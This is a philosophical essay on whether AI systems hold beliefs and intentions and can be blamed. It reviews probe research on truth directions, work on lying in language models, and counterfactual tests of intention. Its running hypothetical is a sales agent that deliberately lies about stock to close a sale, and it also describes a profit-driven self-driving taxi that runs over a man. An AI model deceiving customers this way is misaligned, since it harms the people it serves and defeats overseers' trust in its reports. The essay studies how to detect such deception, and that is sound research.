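In Norman Malcolm's example, a dog chases a cat towards an oak, but the cat swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog misses the swerve and stands barking at the oak. Its owner says the dog thinks the cat is up the oak. This explains the barking and helps her predict that the dog will lose interest if the cat strolls past, though nobody expects the dog to defend its belief. *Belief and representation in nonhuman animals* notes that people explain animals' behaviour by their mental states, as they do with humans.

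Davidson denied that dogs have beliefs. Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs his main argument: to believe anything, a creature must have the concept of belief, which means understanding that it could be wrong, and only creatures with language have that concept. Davidson took the capacity for surprise as a sign that a creature has the concept. Roskies replies that infants who cannot yet speak show surprise by looking longer at events that violate their expectations. If having the concept instead means passing the standard tests of understanding false beliefs, many psychologists think children lack it until about age four, but a two-year-old who says "I think the ball is under the bed" surely has beliefs.

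A defender of Davidson could say that looking longer doesn't show that an infant recognises her mistake. But the defender would then need a more demanding notion of surprise, and a reason why a creature without it couldn't have beliefs. Roskies treats reasonable, predictable behaviour as evidence of belief, though not proof, and the dog shows plenty of such behaviour.

Language affects what a creature can believe or want. According to the commentary *Donald Davidson*, Wittgenstein remarked that a dog can expect its master to beat it, but not to beat it *tomorrow*. Dennett observes that people often have to express a desire in words more specific than the desire itself. A diner who would have been happy with many meals has to order one, such as a two-egg mushroom omelette. Once he has ordered it, he has an interest in getting exactly that if he is a man of his word. Speech can therefore add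 precision and commitment to states that other animals have in a simpler form. This fits Bilgrami's distinction between beliefs that are dispositions and beliefs that are commitments.

The dog's belief is still false, so a defender of constitutive norms could say that it fails to meet the standard for belief. But this does not support claim (b). The owner cares about the dog's error because it explains where the dog is barking, and she doesn't need to judge the belief.

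Human beliefs can also matter without anyone holding the believers to them. A garrison that has never spoken to the raiders across the river might leave fires burning in an empty camp so that the raiders will believe it is occupied. The soldiers work out what the raiders *ought* to conclude from the fires, as the intentional stance requires, but only as a prediction. If the raiders attacked the empty camp, the soldiers would infer that a scout saw the garrison leave, not accuse the raiders of bad reasoning. Dennett mentions a simpler case, in which people design better traps by considering what an animal knows and wants to avoid.

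Someone who puts the normative role first might reply that the soldiers learned to talk about beliefs at home, where they hold each other to what they say. Even if they ascribed beliefs only to the raiders, they would still have to discuss those beliefs with each other. If one soldier says the raiders think the camp is full and another says the raiders have seen through the trick, each can ask the other for evidence. Dennett raises a similar difficulty for his Martians, who could hardly communicate or make bets without ascribing beliefs to one another.

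This is a real concession to the normative view, because the practice of ascribing beliefs may depend on people holding one another to their claims. But those norms apply to the soldier who says what the raiders believe, and she need not apply any norm to the raiders. The garrison cares about the raiders' belief only because of what the raiders will do. So claim (b) is false of the dog's belief and of what the garrison cares about, though it may be true of what people care about in a friend or business partner.

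### When an ascription is useful

Even if intentions mattered mainly for their normative role, that would not show that a system has intentions whenever it is useful to say so. Hieronymi's *The Wrong Kind of Reason* (2005) distinguishes two kinds of consideration that can count in favour of an attitude, only one of which is the right kind of reason for it. The manager who offered a clerk £500 to believe that there were seals gave her only the wrong kind of reason. Similarly, having someone to blame might comfort the customer, and it might suit the firm if she blamed the agent, but neither fact bears on whether the agent intended to deceive her.

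The objection applies even if people cannot do without mental vocabulary, because the usefulness of talking about beliefs does not settle whether there are any. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote Dennett's sketch of an emerging view that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs, although talk of them is "practically indispensable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses mental fictionalists, who similarly regard minds containing beliefs as a useful pretence. Critics answer that pretending is itself a mental state, so the fictionalists need what they deny.

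However, a concept's purpose can help determine what counts as evidence for applying it. Farmers judge drought by soil moisture, while water companies judge it by reservoir levels. The farmers' interest in crops explains why dry soil is evidence of the kind of drought they care about, but whether the soil is dry does not depend on that interest.

In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2021) defends a version of this approach. Suppose a man sincerely says that the working poor deserve as much respect as the highly paid, but is rude to every cleaner he meets. On an "intellectualist" account, his sincere endorsement is enough, or nearly enough, for him to believe it. On Schwitzgebel's account, he fully believes it only if he also acts accordingly. The facts about the man are the same either way. Schwitzgebel recommends the more demanding account on practical grounds, because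 it directs attention to how people act and react in general.

This reply about purpose concerns what someone needs evidence *of*, and it does not treat a desired conclusion as evidence. If a manager wants to know whether he can ask an agent for its reasons, he needs evidence that it can respond to reasons. If he only wants a forecast, evidence that it steadily pursues a goal may be enough. The reply also differs from two views that Fogal contrasts in *Reasons and Belief*. Reasons pragmatists hold that practical benefits can themselves be reasons for a belief, so they would treat the £500 as a possible reason. Defenders of pragmatic encroachment typically hold that practical stakes affect how much evidence a belief needs. For example, a manager might need stronger evidence that a clerk lied before dismissing her than before rechecking her figures.

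People can still abuse this freedom. A firm facing a compensation claim would benefit from a definition of intention loose enough to make the agent the deceiver. One safeguard is to choose the standard before examining the disputed case and test it on a human clerk and a printer. If the standard implies that a printer with a faulty cable has lied, it is too loose.

### Which role comes first

The dispute matters most for systems that people can predict by the intentional stance but cannot hold to commitments. One example is a program that bids for spare parts in overnight auctions. Rival bidders predict its behavior well by supposing that it expects prices to rise before a holiday and wants to buy first. But it cannot answer questions or make promises, and criticism does not affect what it does. Three views of how the predictive and normative roles are related differ on whether the program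 has beliefs and intentions.

| View | What makes something an agent | The bidding program |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation comes first, and norms rest on it | Its beliefs and intentions explain what it does | It is an agent, though nobody can hold it responsible |
| The normative role comes first | It can undertake commitments and answer for them | It only behaves as if it had beliefs and intentions |
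| The standard varies with the purpose | It meets the standard suited to the purpose | It is an agent for a rival planning a bid, but not for a seller who wants its reasons |

If explanation comes first, we have to investigate the program's status. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes this approach to AI systems in general, and much then depends on whether they have stable internal states that play the role of beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that systems like language agents can have beliefs and desires on a wide range of accounts of what those states are.

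Successful prediction is also a more demanding test than it may seem. Dennett grants, half in jest, that a thermostat might have a few "beliefs" about a room and a boiler. But the same device could be connected to a water tank, so little about it makes its states concern temperature. If engineers gave it eyes, some geography and the job of buying fuel, it would be much harder to find another setting in which it would work. Likewise, if the bidding program handles only prices and dates, and could trade electricity unchanged, it hardly has beliefs about pump parts. The case for such beliefs is much stronger if it also reads shipping news and distinguishes compatible seals from incompatible ones.

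This view easily accounts for the dog and the raiders, but it still needs an account of where the norms come from. Predictability alone does not make the program answerable to anyone, whatever the source of the norms.

Those who put the normative role first can grant that the program makes errors. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) distinguishes "thin" normativity, which may apply to any system whose outputs people can evaluate, from stronger forms that involve accountability and justification. The program's price forecast can be wrong in the thin sense, but nobody can ask the program to justify it. Fenoglio describes sceptics who object that current AI systems may act in accordance with reasons but cannot act *for* them. On this view, the program is not an agent, but the raiders are, because they can answer to one another, even though the garrison never asks them to.

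This view has difficulty explaining why the rivals' predictions succeed. Saying that the program behaves *as if* it expected prices to rise describes their success without explaining it. The best explanation may be that some state of the program tracks prices and guides its bids. If so, a defender of this view has to explain why that state is not a belief, and the fact that nobody can question the program seems the wrong sort of reason.

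On the pluralist view, the standard for attributing mental states varies with the purpose. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* considers an elite sportsplayer who makes incorrect statements about how one should play, and says we must choose whether to connect belief mainly with language and deliberation or with action. A pluralist can let that choice depend on who is asking. An opponent wants to know how she will play, while a journalist may want to know which statements she would defend.

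The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that pluralists about everyday psychology think people use it to coordinate, justify and regulate their behavior, as well as to predict it. These uses do not by themselves show that there are different standards for belief, since people can use one concept for many purposes. A pluralist also has to keep the standard fixed within an argument. Suppose a rival says that the bidding program "knew" a seller had mispriced a part, meaning only that this description helps to predict its bid. The seller cannot conclude that the program cheated him if cheating requires a kind of knowledge that one can be held answerable for. He would be changing the meaning of "knew" partway through the argument, which is the mistake Geach attributed to Hart.

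A change of purpose does not remove the need for an explanation either, since the customer's interest in blaming the sales agent does not give it an intention. The most defensible form of pluralism therefore keeps an explanatory requirement for every purpose and adds further requirements for some. To forecast the agent's next promise, the manager needs to know only which states guide its messages. To hold the agent responsible for its last promise, the customer also needs to know whether it can recognise an objection to that promise and change its behaviour in response.

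## Tests for belief and intention in AI systems

Suppose the manager reports that the agent represented the stock as empty when it made the false promise, and that it wrote "Friday" to close the sale. Both claims are about what guided the message, and researchers have developed ways to check each.

Researchers can give people a financial incentive to report their beliefs honestly. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a rule that pays someone one dollar minus the inaccuracy of her stated credence, measured by its squared distance from the truth. A clerk who is 80 per cent sure that there is a seal on the shelf does best by saying so. She can expect 84 cents, but only about 82 cents if she says 95 per cent. A language model can't receive the money, and there is little reason to think it would want it. Its answers are also poor evidence of whether it lies, which is why the credence measure of Hofweber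 and colleagues fails for liars. However, researchers can inspect and alter a model's internal states, and rerun a conversation from the same starting point. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for beliefs inside the model.

### How a probe works

A language model converts each token of a text into a long list of numbers, called activations, which it revises in a series of steps called layers. A probe is a small, separate classifier that researchers train to read information from these activations. To build a probe for truth, they collect sentences they know to be true or false, run each one through the model and save the activations from one layer. They train the probe on some of these activations, labelled "true" or "false", and test it on the rest. The probe never receives the sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out from a brain scan alone whether someone believes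 a claim.

A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and classifies the sentence as true if the total is above a threshold. Suppose a model had only two activations, and the probe used weights of 2 and −1 and a threshold of zero. Activations of 3 and 1 would give a total of 5, so the probe would classify the sentence as true, while activations of 1 and 4 would give −2, so it would classify the sentence as false. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. If the activations for true sentences consistently lie further along this direction than those for false ones, researchers call it a truth direction.

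To examine the sales agent, the firm could rerun the conversation up to the point where the agent had read "none in stock", add the sentence "There are seals in stock" and apply the probe. A reading of "false" would suggest that the agent had registered that there were no seals, whatever it went on to tell the customer. But the result is useful only if the probe has found a state that works like a belief.

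### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for such a state. Each is a matter of degree, and the more fully a state meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

| Criterion | What it requires | An example of failing it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right about things the model should know | The agent reads a clear stock record, but the probe's readings match the record only half the time |
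| Coherence | The readings are consistent and survive rewording | The probe classifies both "there are seals in stock" and "there are no seals in stock" as true |
| Uniformity | The same method works across different subjects | The probe works for stock levels but not for delivery dates |
| Use | The model relies on the state in producing its output | Researchers switch the state from "none" to "some", and nothing the agent writes or orders changes |

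Because beliefs can be false, Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only on settled questions that the model should get right. Someone interpreting an unknown language would similarly start with remarks about the rain before those about monetary policy. A probe that passes on these questions can help to find false beliefs. But accuracy is not enough, because other properties, such as being easy to verify online, tend to go with truth. For the sales agent, one such property is being listed in the stock record. If the record was right in every training example, a probe could score well by tracking either the actual stock or the record. The firm would need some cases where the two differ, such as a record that lists three seals when an email from the warehouse says that the box is empty.

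Researchers can check coherence without knowing which claims are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model should not be confident both that it is and that it isn't. A probe that works on "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also work on a sentence that joins the two. However, a probe could meet this criterion by tracking some other property, such as popular opinion, because what most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent.

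Uniformity has a more practical purpose. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model would still have beliefs in some sense if it tracked truth in one way for geography and in another for prices. But researchers would then need a new probe for each subject and could not extend an old one to questions whose answers they didn't know. Failing this criterion is therefore weaker evidence against belief than failing the criterion of use, which comes closest to what representationalists such as Fodor require.

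To test whether a model uses an internal representation, researchers change the representation and see whether the model's behaviour changes appropriately. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model is asked what to take on a walk in the rain and chooses an umbrella over a newspaper. Researchers then shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now chooses the newspaper, it was probably using that representation.

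This is harder to do with a liar. If the firm changed the lying agent's representation from "none in stock" to "some in stock", the agent would still promise Friday, this time sincerely, so the firm would have to look at its other behavior. If the agent had been using the representation, it should stop ordering replacement seals and avoiding questions about tracking numbers.

### What probes have found

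The early probes did badly on coherence. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on sentences such as "Penguins can fly" and reported high accuracy, but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, which is roughly chance. It stayed low even when they trained the probes on some other negated sentences. A method by Burns and colleagues, which looked for coherent readings without using truth labels, also failed on negations.

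Later work suggests why. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe research by Bürger and colleagues that found two truth-related directions in language models. One separates true sentences from false ones in general, while the other is sensitive to whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. In a simplified example, true affirmative sentences score +1 on both directions and false ones score −1 on both, but true negated sentences score +1 on the general direction and −1 on the other. Training a probe only on affirmative sentences cannot separate the two directions, because their scores always match. If the probe weights them equally, the scores for a true negated sentence add up to zero, which gives no indication of whether the sentence is true.

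Other researchers have since reported better results. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 classifier that used activations from the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, and identified unambiguous truths and falsehoods with 94 per cent accuracy. Linear probes could detect truth most easily in the early to middle layers. A model that gives a wrong answer may therefore have represented the right one in an earlier layer.

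A probe's failure doesn't show that the information is missing from the model. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), researchers trained probes on the activations of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to predict its final answers to multiple-choice questions. A linear probe was right 32 per cent of the time, while an attention probe, a more flexible kind that can combine activations from many points in a text, was right 88 per cent of the time. A flexible probe might compute the answers instead of reading them from the model, so the researchers trained another attention probe on random labels. It scored only 28 per cent, which they regard as no better than chance, so the successful probe was probably reading information that the model already had.

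That experiment concerned what the model was going to answer, which is different from what it took to be true. A probe of this kind should predict "Friday" for the lying sales agent. The firm also needs a probe for truth, because a clear difference between the two readings would be the best evidence of a lie.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the main stream of activations running through a model's layers and on single attention heads, the components that move information from one part of a text to another. The large models did well on accuracy. On use, the models' behavior changed reliably when the researchers pushed activations along the directions the probes had found. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that held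 across subjects, which is evidence of uniformity. Coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard found the results for single heads particularly encouraging, and concluded that they support ascribing beliefs to language models on some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines belief by the role it plays.

This is much stronger evidence than the early probes provided, mainly because it includes interventions. Coherence is still the weak point. If the sales agent's readings for "there are seals in stock" and "the seals have run out" were often both true or both false, the firm could not rely on either to show what the agent took to be true on Thursday.

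*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) provides further evidence about use. The researchers studied questions on which a model rarely gave a false answer by accident but lied more than 90 per cent of the time. When they set to zero the 20 of its 1,024 attention heads that contributed most to lying, the model largely stopped lying, and its rate of false answers fell towards its ordinary error rate. The correct answers must therefore have been available to it while it lied. Shifting its activations away from honesty reduced its honesty rate to zero, with little effect on tasks that did not involve deception.

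### Why probes need behavioural tests

Friedman and Duede argue that a state that met all four criteria might still be what Bratman calls acceptance rather than belief. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, without necessarily believing it. A clerk who doubts the stock record may still accept it when serving customers, because the firm has told her to. Her acceptance guides her answers, covers many subjects and has to be fairly consistent, so a probe might not distinguish a state like hers from belief.

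Philosophers usually distinguish belief from acceptance by what each responds to. A belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede therefore think researchers have to observe a model in many settings, changing the evidence in some and the practical stakes in others. A firm might give its agent the same stock record when a customer wants a spare seal for a drawer and when a hospital needs one for a pump that same night. If the agent relies on the record only for the drawer seal, it may have accepted the record without believing it.

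The agent could also have an ordinary belief but be only fairly sure of it. Someone who thinks the record is probably right will sensibly call the warehouse before promising a hospital anything. To separate these explanations, the firm could ask the agent in both cases how likely the record is to be right, or see whether it offers the same odds on an unrelated forecast. Friedman and Duede also mention that a model's beliefs may be fragmented, with different contexts bringing out different ones. Tests across many contexts might reveal this, but a single probe reading would miss it.

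Herrmann and Levinstein preferred internal evidence partly because they thought models had few ways to affect the world. An agent that orders parts and books couriers has more, so its behaviour gives the firm more evidence. But behaviour can't replace the probe either, since an agent may behave well because it knows the truth or because it follows a simple rule that happens to work. Friedman and Duede accept a role for internal methods and want researchers to combine them with demanding tests of behaviour.

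They reach a similar conclusion about intention. They discuss work by Williams, who looked inside language models for states with the properties that Bratman ascribes to intentions, such as a role in planning. One candidate is a set of internal features that influence which words a model will write, such as the rhyme that ends a couplet. Williams concludes that such states have some but not all of the properties of intentions. Knowing that a model prepares a rhyme in advance does not explain why an agent promised a seal, and most tests of intention rely on behaviour.

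In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) show how such a test can avoid relying on a model's stated reasons. They gave models many choices between two options that differed by degrees on several attributes, so that they could compare the attribute a model named as most important with the one that best explained its choices. The firm could do the same with pairs of draft replies that differ in how candid they are and how likely they are to bring in a sale.

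### Comparing the agent with the best and worst it could have done

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, measure how strongly an agent's behaviour favours a particular outcome. They model the situation by listing its possible states, the actions available in each and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A program then calculates the probability of the outcome under the agent's policy (the rule by which it chooses actions), along with the lowest and highest probabilities that any reasonable policy would have produced.

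intention quotient = (agent's chance − lowest chance) / (highest chance − lowest chance)

A quotient of 1 means that the agent made the outcome as likely as it could, and 0 means as unlikely as it could. The denominator is the *scope of agency*, or how much difference the agent could make. If the scope is small, even a high quotient means little.

Suppose the outcome of interest is the customer falsely believing that there is a seal in stock. Under the sales agent's policy, the chance of this is 0.78. It would still be 0.05 under the most candid policy, because she might misread an honest reply, and only 0.85 under the most misleading one, because she might check the website. The scope is 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80, and the quotient is (0.78 − 0.05) / 0.80, or about 0.91. In their own example, Cano Córdoba and colleagues treat a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intentional behaviour and one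 of 0.25 or less as evidence against it, provided that the scope is at least 0.5. By those thresholds, there is evidence that the agent meant to mislead her.

Their example is a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on an icy road after a parked truck blocks its view. The quotient for the collision was 0.73, but the scope was only 0.18, because the car could have done little to change the outcome. They therefore varied the ice, the pedestrian's caution and the truck to produce similar scenarios in which the car had more control. After 21 scenarios, the quotient was 0.86 and the scope 0.52, which they count as evidence that the car was trying to hit the pedestrian. For a different driving policy, the quotient was 0.14 after 26 scenarios. The result for a third policy was still inconclusive after 100 scenarios, with a quotient of 0.53.

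When a case involves several moments, the method averages the quotients, giving more weight to moments when the agent had more control. It also takes a simple average of the scopes, so adding a moment the agent barely controlled can change the verdict. Suppose the firm's system sends the customer an automatic dispatch notice that the agent can barely influence, with a scope of 0.10 and a quotient of 0.30. Including this notice lowers the average quotient only to about 0.84, but it lowers the average scope to 0.45, which changes the verdict to "not enough evidence" even though the promise is the same. Adding more scenarios may correct this, but an investigator still has to justify where the record of the case begins and ends.

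Belief poses a more serious problem. An agent that relied on an outdated record would send the same reply and receive the same quotient of 0.91, although it was trying to inform the customer. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot access an agent's beliefs, so they claim only that it provides incomplete evidence of intention. Varying the scenario helps with this problem too. If the record is accurate and lists no seals, the honest agent will report the shortage. The chance that the customer is misled might then fall to 0.07, giving a quotient of 0.02 / 0.80, or about 0.03. The lying agent's quotient would still be about 0.91.

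The quotient also doesn't distinguish what an agent aims at from what it merely brings about. A customer who expects a seal on Friday won't buy one elsewhere, so the false promise also makes it very likely that her machine will stand idle all weekend. The quotient for the idle machine could be as high as the one for the false belief, even if the agent gained nothing from it.

### Whether the agent would have acted anyway

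A counterfactual test can separate aims from side effects. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that someone intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had their action made no difference to it. In their example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella, because Rufus stands between him and an inheritance. Louis would still have planted the bomb if it could not affect Sibella, but not if it could not affect Rufus, so he intends to kill only Rufus.

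Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this definition. On their account, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be at least as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed under it. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still start it if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of the car is a side effect.

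Suppose a sale is worth 10 points to the agent, and the customer buys only if she believes there is a seal in stock. With the chances from the previous example, the Friday message is worth 0.78 × 10 = 7.8 points and an honest reply is worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points. The table shows what the honest reply would be worth if a given outcome were made as likely as it is after the Friday message.

| Outcome guaranteed | Value of the honest reply | Is it now as good as the Friday message (7.8)? | Did the agent intend the outcome? |
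|---|---|---|---|
| The customer buys | 7.8 | Yes | Yes |
| The customer believes there is a seal | 7.8 | Yes | Yes, as a means to the sale |
| Her machine stands idle all weekend | 0.5 | No | No |

An agent can cause a false belief without intending to. Suppose a customer asks whether the firm's van goes out on Fridays, and the agent truthfully says that it leaves at noon. She wrongly concludes that her seal will be on it. Answering her question is worth 10 points to the agent, and her conclusion is worth nothing. If she were going to reach that conclusion anyway, the agent would still answer, because answering would be worth 10 points and saying nothing 0. So the agent did not intend her false belief, even if it foresaw it. Ward and colleagues' definition covers only this narrow kind of intention, although the law sometimes also treats a result as intended if someone foresaw it as almost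 certain.

An agent may have several motives for the same act. Suppose another agent gains 6 points from a sale and 6 from a five-star rating. A false promise secures both, but the agent loses 4 points for the risk of a complaint. Lying is then worth 8 points and honesty 0. If the sale is guaranteed, honesty is worth 6, so the agent will still lie to get the rating. If only the rating is guaranteed, it will still lie to get the sale. A firm that tested one motive at a time would wrongly conclude that the agent intended neither. If both are guaranteed, honesty is worth 12 and the agent has no reason to lie. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, and Ward and colleagues, therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would remove the agent's reason to act, and count everything in that set as intended. Requiring the smallest set excludes side effects such as the idle machine.

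The definitions of intention differ on outcomes that depend on luck. In an example from Ward and colleagues, an app recommends videos to maximise the time its user spends watching. Sometimes she falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the app, but the app cannot influence whether this happens. Ward and colleagues show that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending to bring about an outcome wrongly implies that the app intends her to watch only when she falls asleep. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent can intend an outcome only if it believes that its action can make a difference.

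An investigator can't look up how many points a real agent attaches to a sale, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test. The investigator guarantees the outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. They apply this test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which players collect a coin. One program, trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end, ignored a coin placed directly in front of it and ran to the end, so it had never intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many different places stopped to collect the coin.

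Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. When told to make a user say "banana", it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already said "banana", but not if he had said "apple". Another case shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The added sentence was meant only to guarantee the outcome, that the user knew how to make C-4, but it changed more than that. It probably revealed what the instructions were for, or made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. A naive reading of the test would instead imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach him.

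The firm could run the test by replaying the conversation as if the customer had already paid. If the agent now tells her about the shortage, it probably promised Friday in order to make the sale. An agent that sincerely relied on an outdated record would still promise Friday. The firm should also try irrelevant changes, such as mentioning that she has paid for some filters, because models sometimes respond to incidental wording. To find out whether the agent intended her to believe something false, the firm could have her say that a colleague has already told her the seal is there. A deceptive agent can go straight to payment without repeating the claim, while an honest one should correct her.

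But the test could miss the intention of an agent that has no preference for honesty. Once the sale is guaranteed, the honest reply and the false promise are both worth 7.8 points to the agent, so it has no reason to change its reply. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test agrees with their main definition only for agents that reliably do what is best for them and depart from the alternative only when they gain by it. So an agent that keeps lying after the customer has paid may still have lied to get the sale.

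### What a passed test supports

Suppose the firm's probe does well on all four criteria and classifies "there are seals in stock" as false when the agent makes the promise. The agent also ordered more seals that afternoon. In the replays, it admits the shortage if the customer has already paid, but not when the firm makes irrelevant changes. The manager can then reasonably write that the agent represented the stock as empty and that it said Friday in order to sell. These findings would rule out a garbled message, an outdated record and a failure to check, and would give him a sound basis for predicting what the agent will tell the next customer.

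Some philosophers would accept all this and still deny that the agent believed or intended anything in the full sense. On Bilgrami's account, for example, the tests could establish only the agent's dispositions, not whether it had any commitments. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, ascribes agency to a system if it adapts robustly to achieve coherent goals, as though it had beliefs and goals. Agency is only one of his three necessary conditions for being a person. The others are an understanding of other minds and self-awareness, which includes being able to evaluate and change one's own aims. Ward knew of no existing test for this ability in AI systems.

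An agent can also be at fault for an outcome it did not intend. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define degrees of blameworthiness separately from intention. In their example, a doctor honestly thinks a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings, and his patient dies. He did not intend the death, but they would judge him by the risk he should have known about. The agent that never checked the stock is in a similar position.

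Conversely, a system can try to give someone a false belief without doing anything wrong. A poker program may internally represent its hand as weak and raise to make its opponent think the hand is strong. It could pass every test that the sales agent passed, including the counterfactual one, since it would have no reason to raise if the opponent were going to fold anyway. But it doesn't owe its opponent the truth about its cards, because the rules of poker allow bluffing. The customer's complaint depends on a seller owing its customers the truth about its stock, and neither the agent's activations nor its behaviour in the replays can show whether the agent itself owed her that.

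## Whether an AI system can be blamed

If the sales agent owed the customer the truth, she might resent it for lying. She would resent a human clerk because his lie showed how little he cared about her weekend. Strawson argued that holding people responsible consists largely in "reactive attitudes" like this resentment, or like gratitude, which respond to the good will, ill will or indifference that others show us. Beliefs and intentions matter to blame because they help make up the quality of a person's will. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, gives the example of Liana, whose neighbour on a plane spills coffee over her. Resentment makes no sense if turbulence caused the spill, but it does if the neighbour looked at her, smirked and tipped the cup, even though the physical harm is the same.

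### Excuse and exemption

Resentment can be out of place because someone has an excuse or because she is exempt. A person has an excuse if she is a responsible agent but her act did not show ill will or indifference, as with Liana's neighbour if the plane lurched. Someone is exempt if she is not a fit target for resentment at all, as with a small child. Strawson thought that people take the "objective attitude" towards someone who is exempt, managing or training her instead of resenting her. Parents may punish a toddler to help her develop, without thinking that she deserves it.

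Suppose for now that the sales agent is a fit target for blame. It has an excuse if its message was garbled or if it relied on an outdated record, since neither shows indifference to the customer. If it never checked, its ignorance is a weaker excuse, because an agent that cared about the customer would have checked. If it lied, it has no excuse, and it could escape blame only if it were exempt, meaning that it was not a fit target after all.

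An exemption would cover all four agents and make excuses unnecessary, just as nobody needs to excuse a vending machine for failing during a power cut. A manager who defends the agent by saying "It couldn't have known, the record was wrong" is treating it as something that might have been to blame. Experiments show that people blame robots to some extent, but they may be mistaken to do so, as Liana would be if she resented her neighbour for the turbulence.

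### Moral agency without mental states

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that a moral agent need not have free will or mental states. On their account, a system qualifies if it interacts with its environment, can change its own state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. If such a system does good or harm, it is a source of moral good or evil. This view has practical appeal because harm is usually easier to establish than intention, and people can modify a dangerous system or switch it off before settling whether it has a mind.

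However, the view leaves out what Strawson thought people blame one another for. Like the trading town's practice of judging only by results, it can't explain why the lie, but not the garbled message, is a reason for resentment. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) calls such accounts highly revisionary. Semler does allow that an agent's actions can be morally wrong even if the agent can't be responsible for them, but holds that even wrongdoing requires the capacity to act intentionally.

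### The comparison with companies

The philosopher Christian List compares AI systems with group agents such as companies, which he takes to have something like beliefs and intentions without having a human mind. People blame a company for polluting a river even if no single employee decided to pollute it, because the company has policies, keeps records and makes decisions. If a company can be responsible in its own right, an agent doesn't need a brain or body of its own to be responsible.

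List's later paper *Can AI systems have free will?* sets out three conditions for free will, which many philosophers treat as a precondition of responsibility. The system must act on states such as beliefs and desires, it must have more than one course of action open to it, and those states must make the difference to what it does. The lying sales agent arguably meets all three conditions. The agent behind the garbled message fails the third, because the fault produced the words whatever the agent intended. List argues that software can meet the second condition even if its circuits can do only one thing at a time, because alternatives belong to the agent and not to its physical parts. He argues that Martin Luther, who supposedly said "I can do no other" when asked to renounce his criticism of the Church, could have renounced it, but only by abandoning his values. An AI agent that never lies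 to customers might likewise be able to lie.

The comparison with companies is weakest when it comes to what follows blame. A company has members who can feel ashamed, apologise and lose money. Semler notes that a company therefore has conscious members even if it is not itself conscious, so a critic can accept that companies are responsible and still think responsibility requires a conscious being somewhere. An AI sales agent has no members. The people around it belong to the firm that uses it, and blaming them is not the same as blaming the agent.

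### Ruthlessness in a taxi

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that some AI systems can be blameworthy in the attributability sense. They compare Travis, a human taxi driver who cares only about profit, with Tesber, a self-driving taxi that has the same goal. Both have learned that obeying traffic rules usually pays, but that breaking them can save time when nobody is watching. One night Travis comes across a man lying in a narrow lane. He can't drive round him, and stopping or turning back would take time, so he runs the man over. Tesber does the same thing in the same situation. Travis is plainly ruthless, and if his indifference is enough to make him blameworthy, it is hard to see why Tesber's would not be enough to make it blameworthy too.

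One answer is that Tesber is "indifferent" only as a figure of speech. Altehenger and colleagues respond with a theory by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, on which caring about something means desiring it for its own sake. Someone is blameworthy for an act if a desire for something bad explains it, or if the lack of a desire for something good does. Whether Tesber can have desires depends on what desires are:

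- If desires are dispositions to act, as on Stalnaker's definition, Tesber wants profit.
- If a desire is a state whose function is to cause certain actions, design or training can give Tesber's states that function.
- If wanting something means having a learning system that treats it as a reward, as Arpaly and Schroeder hold, many AI systems want things.
- If a desire is a disposition to feel pleasure, the answer depends on whether AI systems can feel anything.

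The reward theory fits Tesber, an imagined system that learns on the job, better than it fits a language model whose training ends before customers use it. Such a model might have desires under the first two theories but not under the reward theory.

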